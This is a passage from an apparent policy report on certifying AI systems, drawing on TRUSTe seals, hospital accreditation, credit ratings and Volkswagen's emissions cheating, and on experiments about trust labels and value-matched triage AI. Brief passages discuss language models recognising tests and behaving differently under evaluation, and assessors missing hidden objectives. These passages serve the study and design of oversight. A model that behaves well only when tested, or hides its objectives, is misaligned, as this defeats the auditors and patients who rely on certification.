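Audits were compulsory in Gujarat, but when certification is voluntary, a buyer also has to consider who applies for it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) compared websites with and without a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of such seals. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board included Edelman. Its software visited about half a million popular sites, entered a new email address in each sign-up form to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on test machines to check for spyware.

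By these tests, 50 of the 924 sites with the seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. Sites with the seal were still more likely to be untrustworthy after Edelman controlled for popularity and type, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

Adverse selection among applicants can explain this. A site that spreads spyware needs a seal to reassure visitors more than a famous shop does. If the issuer checks little, spyware sites apply more often and get certified.

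Edelman derives an exact condition from Bayes' rule. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

share of trustworthy sites that have it > share of untrustworthy sites that have it.

In his data, the shares were 0.17% and 0.38%, so seeing the seal should have more than halved a visitor's odds that a site was trustworthy.

What a voluntary certificate is worth depends on who applies as well as on the assessor. Suppose that of 100 good and 100 bad triage advisers on the market, 20 good ones and 60 bad ones apply. The assessor passes all the good ones and catches 60% of the bad ones. That leaves 20 good and 24 bad advisers with certificates, and 80 good and 76 bad without, so a hospital would do slightly better to pick an adviser without one. A hospital therefore cannot judge a voluntary certificate from the miss rates and false-alarm rates in auditing games unless it also knows something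 about who applied.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Both figures describe the application process rather than what happened after a site got its seal. Edelman cites a report of two revocations in ten years, and notes that none of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe received from January 2003 onwards led it to require a change from a member.

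In TRUSTe's defence, its standard covered privacy policies and had no rule against spyware or excessive email, so a site could meet the standard and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. If so, the standard left out what people cared about, and people misunderstood the seal.

The seal also seems to have become less reliable over time. None of its 28 holders in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of all 1,554 holders in January 2006. (The 5.4% above covers only holders among the most popular sites.) Edelman had to judge the early holders by their later behaviour, so the trend is approximate. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then exploit because users were slow to notice the change. A seal for AI systems could decline in the same way if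 the most careful developers are the first to get it.

A stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, did better. It required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and to have a good record of handling complaints. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, although the difference from uncertified sites could be due to chance. But BBBOnLine was slow, issued only 631 certificates and eventually stopped taking applications.

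### Accredited hospitals

Many researchers consider hospital accreditation a successful form of certification. The largest comparison, *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018), gives that view less support. It covered more than 4 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over to 4,400 hospitals. Of those hospitals, 3,337 had paid a private body, usually The Joint Commission, for accreditation, and 1,063 had not.

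| Outcome, adjusted for differences between hospitals | Accredited | Not accredited |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, 15 medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, six kinds of surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgical | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' rating, out of five stars | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Only the differences in medical readmissions and patients' ratings were statistically significant by the study's criteria, and one favored accreditation while the other went against it. Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality. That conclusion is a little too strong for the medical patients. Their 0.4 percentage point difference in mortality missed a deliberately strict threshold, but if it were real and due to accreditation, it would mean one fewer death for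 every 250 patients.

More importantly, state agencies inspected the hospitals without accreditation. The study therefore compares private with public inspection, and it can't show what would happen without either.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and cites a count in which 79% of 170 articles favoured accreditation or certification. Such a count gives weak studies the same weight as strong ones. Some of the favourable research also comes from the accreditors. For example, *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) examined the link between accreditation and standard measures of care, and most of the team worked for The Joint Commission, an accreditor.

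A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, found 15 studies in which accreditation had a positive effect on patients' outcomes and five in which it had no effect. No study found overall harm. The favourable comparisons of death rates came from only two schemes, one American and one Danish. Several of these comparisons were between hospitals that met more of the accreditation standards and hospitals that met fewer. A well-run hospital might do better on both the standards and survival without one causing the other.

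Studies that compare the same hospitals before and after accreditation avoid part of this problem, but outcomes may have been improving anyway. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* found that 30-day mortality among South Korean heart attack and stroke patients was lower after their hospitals gained accreditation. In Mexico, the average death rate at accredited hospitals also fell, from 12.0 before accreditation to 10.5 after. However, *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, which included 420 hospitals without accreditation, concluded that accreditation did not improve care.

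*Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during surprise Joint Commission inspections with those admitted up to three weeks before or after. Of the first group, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the second. In major teaching hospitals the rates were 5.93% and 6.41%. Staff seem to have been more careful during inspections, and the benefit disappeared when the inspectors left. This is good evidence that inspection can change behaviour, and also that a hospital's behaviour during an inspection is slightly better than usual. Language models that recognise a test raise a similar problem, although evaluators do not expect the test to improve the models permanently.

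### Four certificates that failed

In each of four well-known failures, it is fairly clear which link in the chain of reliance broke.

Before 2008, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. Scholl's *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* describes how a bank could go to a more compliant agency if an analyst doubted that a bundle deserved AAA, the highest rating. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's had rated AAA in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad forecasts of house prices were also to blame, so the downgrades alone don't prove that the agencies were biased. Duflo and colleagues cite two findings that bear more directly on bias. At one agency, the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with customers. The other finding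 compares an agency that charged the companies it rated with one that charged investors. Their ratings differed more where the first agency had more business at stake.

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, and about 300,000 women around the world received its products. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had approved the company's quality system. Its inspectors visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, so the company could hide the silicone before they arrived. They never tested an implant or checked the purchase records. In 2017, the European Union's highest court ruled that the certifier had no general duty to make surprise visits, test implants or check records unless it had evidence that something was wrong. EU law now requires surprise visits at least every five years.

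Boeing's own employees did part of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, because the US aviation regulator, the FAA, lets a manufacturer's employees approve much of a new aircraft on its behalf. Boeing gave the aircraft software that could push the nose down based on readings from a single sensor. During development, it made the software about four times as powerful, and many of the FAA officials assessing the aircraft didn't know. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that its employees had conflicts of interest when they acted for the regulator.

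Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official laboratory test from signs such as speed and steering movements. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Even honest and competent testers could therefore get the wrong result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

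Paying the assessor differently might have improved the credit ratings. It would not have stopped Volkswagen from cheating on its emissions tests, and it would have done little to expose the breast implant fraud if the certifier had still announced its visits.

### When leniency pays

Economists have built formal models of assessors' incentives. Their basic logic fits in one line. An assessor who cares only about money will pass a bad product if

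future business lost by refusing > chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

Suppose that refusing to certify the triage vendor would lose the assessor $200,000 in fees over the next few years, that one in ten false certificates is discovered, and that discovery costs the assessor $1 million. The expected penalty for a false certificate is $100,000, so the assessor is better off financially issuing one. If repeat tests raised the chance of discovery to 30%, the expected penalty would be $300,000, and refusing would cost the assessor less.

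The reforms in Gujarat changed both sides of this inequality. Random assignment and pooled payment removed most of the risk that an auditor would lose business by being strict, and repeat readings raised the chance of exposure. Higher pay matters mainly if someone is checking the auditor's work, because only then does the auditor risk losing that pay. Duflo and colleagues cite evidence for this from hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when audits were reasonably likely.

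Competition between certifiers doesn't necessarily make their ratings more reliable. In *The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro model a market in which rating agencies' customers can shop around and some investors take ratings at face value. Agencies inflate ratings more when there are many trusting investors and when they have less to lose from a damaged reputation, as in a boom. Two competing agencies can serve investors worse than a monopoly would, because a customer who dislikes one rating can buy another. Edelman cites a different model, in which a certifier prefers to reveal only whether a product meets a minimum standard. By that reasoning, a hospital that wants to know an AI system's error rates should expect a certifier to report only that the system passed.

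### The dispute over licensed private certifiers

The argument about who should assess AI centres on these precedents. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark proposed that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that missed its targets.

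Fathom's model of independent verification organisations (IVOs), which an early draft of California's SB 813 followed, is similar, but its verifiers certify companies and have less power to punish them. According to Scholl, it leaves out Hadfield and Clark's idea that a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties without giving up the customer. That matters for the inequality above, because a verifier whose only sanction is to refuse the certificate loses income whenever it is strict.

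Scholl, an independent policy analyst, thinks that IVOs would do the minimum the government allows, as quickly and cheaply as possible. The credit rating agencies also had official recognition, and for years leniency made business sense. The penalties came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. He adds that AI could be worse in one respect, because some buyers might prefer a lightly checked product with more features if other people bear much of the risk. Buyers of buildings often favour strict fire codes because they don't want their buildings to burn down.

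Fathom has since conceded part of this. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published after the federal draft bill of June 2026, argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks such as loss of control, and voluntary for harm to individual people and property. It accepts that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better.

Certification would be voluntary for the triage adviser, which creates a risk of adverse selection. Legal protection, one of the incentives in Fathom's model, is most valuable to vendors who expect lawsuits, who may also have the worst advisers. A strict test could still keep those vendors out, but a lax one would give them both the seal and the protection. The more generous the incentives for applying are, the stricter the test should be.

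### Remedies, and how far they carry over to AI

The participants have suggested several remedies, most of which have some precedent:

- *Random assignment.* An official body picks the assessor, as in Gujarat. Scholl objects that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to make IVOs innovate.
- *Pooled payment.* Companies pay into a common fund, which pays the assessors. According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework supports pooled funding along with safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, while OpenAI would let developers hire their own auditor.
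- *Re-checks.* A second team repeats a random sample of the first team's work.
- *An auditor of auditors.* Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit body that could withdraw an assessor's accreditation, working to standards that the government approves. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of US public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Such a body needs penalties that hurt. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, faced a fine of just $745,000.

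Gujarat's method would suit claims about the triage adviser's behaviour quite well. A health authority could choose the assessor at random, pay it from a levy on vendors, and have a second panel of doctors relabel a fifth of the cases. Re-checks are in one way easier for AI than for factories, because a second team can run the same version of the adviser on the same notes, while chimney smoke changes from day to day.

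Random assignment also needs enough assessors and enough customers. The trial in Gujarat had 42 audit firms in its first year and hundreds of factories. Only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, and few organisations can assess them. An assessor that examines one of these companies this year will probably work with it again soon, so the assessor will want to stay on good terms with it. There are more vendors of hospital software, so random assignment could work better for them than for the companies whose models they build on.

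Claims about an AI system's aims are much harder to re-check. The engineers in Gujarat had instruments that measured the pollution itself. A second assessor looking for a hidden objective has roughly the same tools as the first and may miss the same things. In that case, a bonus for agreeing with the second assessor would reward the first for missing them. Test recognition is also harder to find in a language model than it was in Volkswagen's cars. Volkswagen's engineers had written software to recognise tests, and investigators could find it. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no separate piece of code to find.

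Using outcomes to identify and correct a bad certifier will also take longer for AI. Lam and colleagues had data on 4 million admissions and still couldn't tell whether a difference of 0.4 percentage points was real. An AI adviser that is updated monthly will never build up such a record for any single version. For the catastrophic risks on Fathom's compulsory list, nobody would want to wait for harmful outcomes to accumulate.

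Planted flaws could replace repeat readings. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical argument by Rahman (2012) for a contract in which the employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the inspector reports it. Auditing games do this with AI models, and a body that checks assessors could include a few models with planted flaws in each assessor's normal workload. The assessors would have to be unable to recognize the altered models. This would be difficult with a famous model but feasible with one of many triage advisers.

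This would also weaken Scholl's objection to random assignment. The official body could still draw assessors by lot but weight the draw to favor those that had caught more of the planted flaws and raised fewer false alarms. Assessors would then compete for work by being accurate, at least about the kinds of flaw that someone had thought to plant.

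## How people respond to certificates: experiments and surveys

Even an honest and accurate assessor helps patients only if nurses respond sensibly to the certificate. A nurse who ignores it gains nothing from the assessor's work, and one who stops checking the AI adviser because of it could miss errors she would have caught. Most experiments on AI certificates measure whether people trust a certified system more, and few examine whether people trust the systems that deserve it.

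### More trust and better trust

Trust is *calibrated* if it rises and falls with how reliable a system is. A hospital with calibrated trust prefers the more reliable of two systems. A nurse with calibrated trust also follows a system's advice when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. A certificate can help the hospital choose, but a plain seal doesn't help the nurse tell which recommendations to doubt.

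How much a certificate improves the choice between systems depends on more than its effect on trust. If people have nothing else to go on, then

extra trust in good systems = effect of the certificate on trust × (share of good systems that have it − share of bad systems that have it).

Suppose a certificate adds 9 points to people's trust on a 100-point scale, and 80% of good advisers and 20% of bad ones have it. People then trust good advisers 5.4 points more than bad ones on average. If equal shares of good and bad advisers have the certificate, the difference is zero, however much it raises trust. Untrustworthy websites were more likely than others to have TRUSTe's privacy seal, so a more persuasive seal would have misled visitors more.

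An experiment with an imaginary system can measure only how a certificate affects trust. It can't measure what share of certified systems are aligned, because that depends on the assessor and on who applies. A large effect on trust is therefore good if the certificate is strict but bad if it is lax.

### Experiments in which trust rose

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) used an existing seal, the Swiss Digital Trust Label. To earn it, a digital service has to meet 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The researchers interviewed 12 people and surveyed a sample of 302 others that matched the Swiss population in age and gender.

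Each survey participant chose one low-stakes use of AI (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison) and one high-stakes use (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval). They rated an AI system for each use from 0 to 100, read about the label, and then rated both systems again as if the systems had earned it.

| Rating | Without the label | Average rise with the label |
|---|---|---|
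| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 9.1 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 8.4 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 4.6 |

Scharowski and colleagues report effect sizes between 0.27 and 0.51 standard deviations, which they call small to medium. Judging from their figures, they divided each average rise by the spread of the individual rises. Dividing instead by the spread of the original ratings gives about 0.3 for trust in high-stakes systems, a figure that is easier to compare with other experiments. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less than an unlabelled low-stakes one.

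The survey had no comparison group that rated the systems twice without hearing about a label. Some of the rise may therefore come from participants giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

It's also unclear whether the extra trust was justified. None of the label's four categories concerns how often an AI system gives the right answer, and "reliability" covers matters such as keeping the service running. The label gave people who worried about the privacy of their medical data a good reason to trust a diagnosis system more, but not people who took it to mean that the diagnoses were accurate. We can't distinguish these two groups from the survey results.

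Some interviewees noticed this gap. One suggested adding a criterion that the AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%, and others warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought "fair user interaction" covered what they had expected, compared with 11 for security.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects in three experiments. Participants imagined applying for a job at a company that uses "MyJob", a fictional AI system, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a label for trustworthy AI with a short explanation. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and honesty, and their intention to use such systems.

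| Experiment | Participants | Label | Competence | Goodwill and honesty | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Simple | +0.95 | +0.84 | +1.10 |
| 2 | 232 | Simple | +2.06 | +1.53 | +2.21 |
| 2 | The same 232 | With seven principles | +2.63 | +1.97 | +2.46 |
| 3 | 846 | With seven principles | +0.79 | +0.94 | +0.64 |

The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The first two experiments used the same simple label and imaginary system, and recruited participants, mostly young people in Germany, in the same way. Yet the effect on perceived competence was twice as large in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (0.52 to 1.38, and 1.75 to 2.36) don't overlap. The third experiment, whose participants roughly matched the British population, is probably the best guide to the size of the effect.

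De Almeida and colleagues also included low-stakes systems and found no sign that the stakes changed the label's effect. This is compatible with the Swiss survey, in which the label raised trust by 2.5 points more when the stakes were high. That difference is about 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, which falls within de Almeida and colleagues' interval for the same difference in perceived competence (−0.29 to 0.36).

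Each participant in the third experiment rated two systems. People who had seen a certified system rated an uncertified one 0.30 points lower for competence than people who had seen only uncertified ones, and they were less willing to use it. These lower ratings would be useful if every good adviser had a certificate, but they would unfairly hurt a small vendor that has a good adviser and can't afford an audit.

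Nobody in these three experiments received advice from the imaginary systems, so the results can't show whether the label helped people tell good advice from bad.

### Experiments in which it hardly changed

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online experiment in which seals generally made no difference to people's trust in an AI system, but did raise it among participants who trusted the institution issuing the seal. That could help explain why results vary, since an invented issuer has no reputation. Participants wanted formal verification (a mathematical proof about the system) the most, even though they understood seals for it the least.

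Formal verification didn't do much better when people had to decide about money. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, asked 520 people to imagine that they had inherited money and could let an adviser invest some of it. There were four groups, each with a different adviser:

- an AI adviser with no further information
- an AI adviser that a reliable agency had certified for unbiased processes
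- an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it takes the customer's investment preferences into account
- a certified human adviser

The type of adviser had almost no effect on trust or the amount invested, but it did affect how well people felt they understood the adviser. The abstract reports a higher median investment with the verified adviser (€65,000 against €50,000), but only as a description of the sample. It also gives the sum available as €10,000, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The investment figures are too doubtful to support a claim that proofs make people invest more.

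The proof and the certificate also covered different claims, so even a clear difference between the groups would not have shown that people find proofs more convincing than certificates. The reason could have been that people care more about their preferences than about bias.

The participants then learned whether the investment had succeeded, which substantially changed their trust. They probably gave the result too much weight. Suppose a good adviser makes money in 60% of years and a poor one in 50%. One successful year then multiplies the odds that the adviser is good by only 1.2. A nurse who sees an adviser catch one heart attack could also give that single success too much weight.

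### When a certified system performs badly

In the most useful experiment for calibration, 644 people learned whether an AI system was certified and then used it to identify bacterial infestations. The systems also differed in reliability. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect* summarises this academic study but gives averages without their margins of error. OwnYourAI sells advice on AI governance, so it has an interest in certification.

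Before they used the system, participants rated their trust in a certified system at 3.53 on average, compared with 3.19 for an uncertified one. They rated their vigilance, meaning how closely they intended to watch for errors, at 3.67 for the certified system and 3.87 for the uncertified one. These differences of 0.34 and 0.20 points are more informative than the percentages OwnYourAI presents, a 10.65% rise in trust and a 5.2% fall in vigilance, because the percentages depend on how the researchers numbered the scale. If they had numbered every answer one lower, the same rise in trust would be about 16%.

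After participants had used the system, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust or vigilance. The system's reliability was the strongest predictor of both. This is encouraging, because people seem to have relied on their own experience instead of the assessor's judgement.

That may not happen in an emergency department. Participants could apparently see within one session whether the system was reliable. If the triage adviser makes one dangerous error in 1,000 patients and a nurse sees 20 patients a shift, an error will occur about once every 50 of her shifts. She may not learn about it, because the patient has moved to another ward or gone home. Her experience would do little to correct the expectations the certificate created, so the lower vigilance could last for months.

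People also expected more from a certified system, so its errors disappointed them more, and this in turn lowered their trust. The researchers estimated this *indirect effect* by combining the link from certificate to disappointment with the link from disappointment to trust. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of trust at the end, because the researchers assigned the certificates but could not assign the disappointment, and less trusting people may be more easily disappointed.

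Trust in a bad system ought to fall, so this reaction may be good for users. The danger for certification is that people might also stop believing the certificates of good systems. The experiment gave no result on that.

OwnYourAI's most surprising finding is that certificates supported "appropriate reliance", especially on unreliable systems. It measured this as *relative AI reliance*, which is how often people accept the system's advice when it is correct and they would have been wrong on their own. One plausible explanation is that people gave up on an uncertified system after a few errors and ignored its good advice too, while people who saw a certificate kept considering the advice.

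This measure covers only half of what a nurse needs. If she and an unreliable adviser disagree about 100 patients, the adviser might be right about 40 of them and she might be right about the other 60.

| How often she follows the adviser | When it is right | When it is wrong | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 50% | 50% | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| The certificate makes her follow all advice more | 70% | 70% | 28 + 18 = 46 |
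| The certificate makes her follow only good advice more | 70% | 50% | 28 + 30 = 58 |

Relative AI reliance rises from 50% to 70% in both rows with a certificate, but her decisions get worse in one row and better in the other. OwnYourAI does not report how often people followed wrong advice, so the result shows that certificates can reduce one kind of mistake, but patients might still be worse off.

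### Why the results differ

Sample size may explain some of the disagreement. If Tausch and colleagues' four groups were equal, each had 130 people. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed an effect like the one in the Swiss survey, which was about 0.3. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one on perceived competence in de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, which was about 0.65, so sample size probably doesn't explain that conflict.

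The effect of a certificate probably also depends on what it covers. A certificate of unbiased processes is of little use to a customer who is afraid of losing money. In the Swiss interviews, people worried mainly about what happens to their data, and the Swiss label covers data protection, among other things. De Almeida and colleagues used a much broader claim. In their third experiment, participants read that experts had checked the system against criteria for trustworthy AI, and soon afterwards rated how much they trusted it. It would be easy to agree that the system was trustworthy, especially since it didn't exist.

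A label's effect could also depend on people's initial trust. Tausch and colleagues cite work by Adam and colleagues (2020) on a *trust tipping point*: seals raise trust in systems that people distrust, but add nothing once trust is high enough. The Swiss figures fit this, because the label helped more with high-stakes systems, which people trusted less to begin with. But the reason could simply be that someone who already gives a system 95 out of 100 has little room to go higher.

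A certificate also seems to matter most when people have nothing else to judge by. Its effect on trust faded once participants had used the bacteria system, and in the experiment with investment advisers, news of a gain or loss affected trust more than the certificate did. Certificates may therefore have more influence on a hospital's decision to buy a system than on a nurse's trust in it a year later. None of these experiments varied how closely a system's values matched the participants' own, though researchers have done so in trials of medical triage.

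### Seals, grades, summaries and warnings

An assessor can report the same result as a seal, a grade, a one-page summary or a full report. No experiment described here compared all four formats for one system, but several tested some of them.

A more detailed seal can be more persuasive without being more informative. De Almeida and colleagues' longer label listed seven principles of trustworthy AI, and people rated the system's competence 0.55 points higher with it than with the simple label. But the list would be the same on every certified system, so people can't use it to judge how well a particular system performs.

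People seem to care which part of a vendor's work the assessor examined. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) reports that for high-risk uses, people trust a certificate for the application itself more than one for the development process or the company's management system. For low-risk uses, a certificate for the management system seems to work best. The preference for high-risk uses is sensible, since good procedures don't guarantee good advice, but it helps only if the certificate states clearly what it covers.

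A seal also doesn't distinguish among the systems that pass. Suppose tests show that one adviser fails on at most 0.1% of patients and another on at most 1%. Both would earn a seal that allows 2%. A graded label, like the coloured Nutri-Score on European food packets, could show the difference. Pfeuffer (2026) points out that people may trust an AI system more or less than it deserves. Grades could narrow that gap if they follow a measured quantity such as the error rate. Assessors have no such measurement for hidden objectives, so a green grade would suggest far more certainty than the results of auditing games support.

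Experiments with news headlines show the limits of a label that people can only accept or ignore. Nichols (2024) studied a system in which people who share a headline can certify it. When certifying had a cost, people shared more true headlines and fewer false ones, so a certificate could have been useful evidence that a headline was true. In a second experiment, with 2,003 participants, readers rated certified headlines as more accurate whether they were true or false. The label didn't help readers spot the false headlines among the certified ones, though they might still be better informed on average if most certified headlines are true.

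Labels can move trust in the wrong direction. ScienceBlog's *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts* describes an experiment with 433 people in which labeling social media posts as AI-generated lowered trust in true posts about science and raised it in false ones. These labels disclosed the source of a post but did not certify anything. Their designers presumably expected them to make readers more careful, so the result is a reason to test a label before requiring it.

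A certificate could also carry a warning about a known weakness. The largest of these experiments tested warnings about *sycophancy*, the tendency of an AI system to agree with its users even when they are wrong. In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take their side. A banner stayed above the conversation throughout, in one of three versions, while a fourth group saw none:

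- a notice that the chatbot is AI and not human
- a warning that it may agree with users even when they are wrong
- the same warning, with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being

The plain notice had no detectable effect. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. They also made people slightly less likely to want to use it again. But participants who had seen a warning were about as convinced as the others that they had been in the right, and no more willing to repair the relationship.

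The paper's title slightly overstates its results. The warnings reduced people's conviction that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither result was statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.19 and 0.20, which exceed the 0.15 that the researchers had set in advance as the smallest effect worth detecting. The estimates are also close to the 0.11 reduction in trust in the chatbot's performance. The warnings may therefore have had a small effect on the chatbot's influence too.

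Even the largest effect consistent with the data would be too small for a hospital to rely on. If the triage adviser tends to agree with tired nurses, telling them so in a banner might lower their opinion of it without changing what they do. The hospital would be safer correcting the adviser, or at least having it propose a category before nurses enter their own.

The nurse could learn from a short summary when to be careful, which she can't learn from a seal or a general warning. For example, she might read that the assessor tested the adviser only on adults, and that most of its errors involved underrating heart attacks in women. She could then check those cases more closely and rely on the adviser elsewhere. The hospital's buyers would still need the full report, with the number of cases, the failures and the terms of payment. Giving nurses the summary and buyers the full report seems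 sensible, but somebody should test whether nurses remember the summary on a busy night.

### What people say they want

People strongly favour certificates when researchers ask them directly. In the Swiss survey, 81% preferred an AI system with a label and 6% preferred one without. About 71% expected to accept an AI's decision more readily if it had a label, and 63% would rather see the label on their high-stakes system than on their low-stakes one. Only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns.

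These answers overstate how much a label changes people's minds. A label raised the same participants' ratings by only 5 to 9 points out of 100. Investors show a similar gap. In a study by Todd and Seay (2020), cited by Tausch and colleagues, about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations or certificates very important in choosing a financial adviser, but a certificate made almost no difference in Tausch and colleagues' own experiment.

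The wording of the questions explains part of this. "Would you prefer a system with a label?" offers a benefit with no drawback, so respondents have little reason to say no. A more realistic question would include a drawback, such as a higher price for the certified adviser or a year's wait for it when an uncertified one might already save lives. A regulator can't tell from the 81% how many people would accept the higher price or the delay.

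Questions about compulsory testing have the same problem, and the answers also depend on which systems people have in mind. Scharowski and colleagues cite an earlier survey of people and organisations involved in AI audits. The respondents thought that audits should be mandatory, but 53% wanted this only for high-stakes systems. Reporting only that they support mandatory audits would leave out this limit. Because the respondents work in or around auditing, their answers are a poor guide to what the public wants.

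Another difficulty is that survey researchers can ask people whether they want a test that doesn't exist. Most people would presumably agree that an independent body should check medical AI for hidden objectives, but fewer might support making the check compulsory after hearing how often assessors in auditing games missed planted flaws. A fair question would describe what the test can detect.

The twelve Swiss interviewees also wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they assess, and one suggested that a non-governmental organisation do the certifying. The group is small, but its preference fits the results of the trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat.

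People who want an independent certifier may still struggle to recognise one. For *Britain's trust problem*, Amtivo showed 1,560 British adults ten real trust marks, none of them specific to AI, and three that it had invented. About 32% said they recognised an invented one. Amtivo sells certification and ran the survey as marketing, and some respondents may have ticked a logo because it looked familiar rather than because they trusted it. But an invented seal on an AI triage adviser could also look familiar, so a hospital should look up the certificate in the issuer's public register instead of relying on the logo.

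## Trials of value-matched AI advisers in medical triage

Researchers in a US military programme called In the Moment have measured people's values, set AI systems to match or oppose those values, and asked people which system they would trust with triage decisions. The programme concentrates on cases where experts disagree even though they have the same facts. In a demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), an AI had to decide whether to first treat a thief or the less seriously injured person who had tried to stop him. With no special instructions, it chose the thief. When the researchers set it to value moral merit highly, it chose the other person.

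An assessor can't mark either answer wrong without deciding whose values count. *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), the call for proposals from DARPA, the US defence research agency that funds the programme, therefore suggests judging an AI by how closely it resembles people already trusted with such decisions. The idea comes from medical imaging, according to DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022). Radiologists draw the edge of an organ in slightly different places, and a program does well if its line falls among theirs. The comparison is imperfect because radiologists are all trying to find an organ's real edge, while two medics who disagree about the thief may want different things. An AI that falls within the range of expert opinion could still be wrong, because the experts it resembles could be wrong.

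### Measuring, matching and scoring

Participants begin by answering *probes*, short triage dilemmas that each reveal one attribute of the person deciding. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of conference slides, list four attributes:

- *Merit focus*: how far someone prioritises patients by their moral responsibility for the situation
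- *Affiliation focus*: how far someone prioritises patients with ties to their own military unit
- *Personal safety*: how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous
- *Search or stay*: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the current ones

People don't apply their values the same way every time. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) therefore describe each attribute by a distribution of choices instead of a single number. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but they used far fewer and smoothed the results statistically.

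The researchers then prompted an AI to match a target profile. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version, in which the prompt defined an attribute such as fairness. The model answered each dilemma five times as someone high in that attribute and five times as someone low in it. If the target was high, each "high" answer counted as a vote for the option it chose, and each "low" answer as a vote against the option it chose. With Meta's Llama 2 13B, this method raised the share of choices that matched the target from about 50% to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. Falcon 7B hardly improved. Both are small models from 2023.

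Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a version the company built, in which the language model only rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute. A simple formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target profile. Suppose the target is a medic who scores 0.8 for merit focus and 0.2 for affiliation focus. Option A rates 0.9 and 0.7 on these attributes, and option B rates 0.5 and 0.3. The straight-line distance from the medic's profile is 0.51 for A and 0.32 for B, so the AI picks B. An assessor could check the ratings and the arithmetic separately, which is harder when a language model makes the whole decision.

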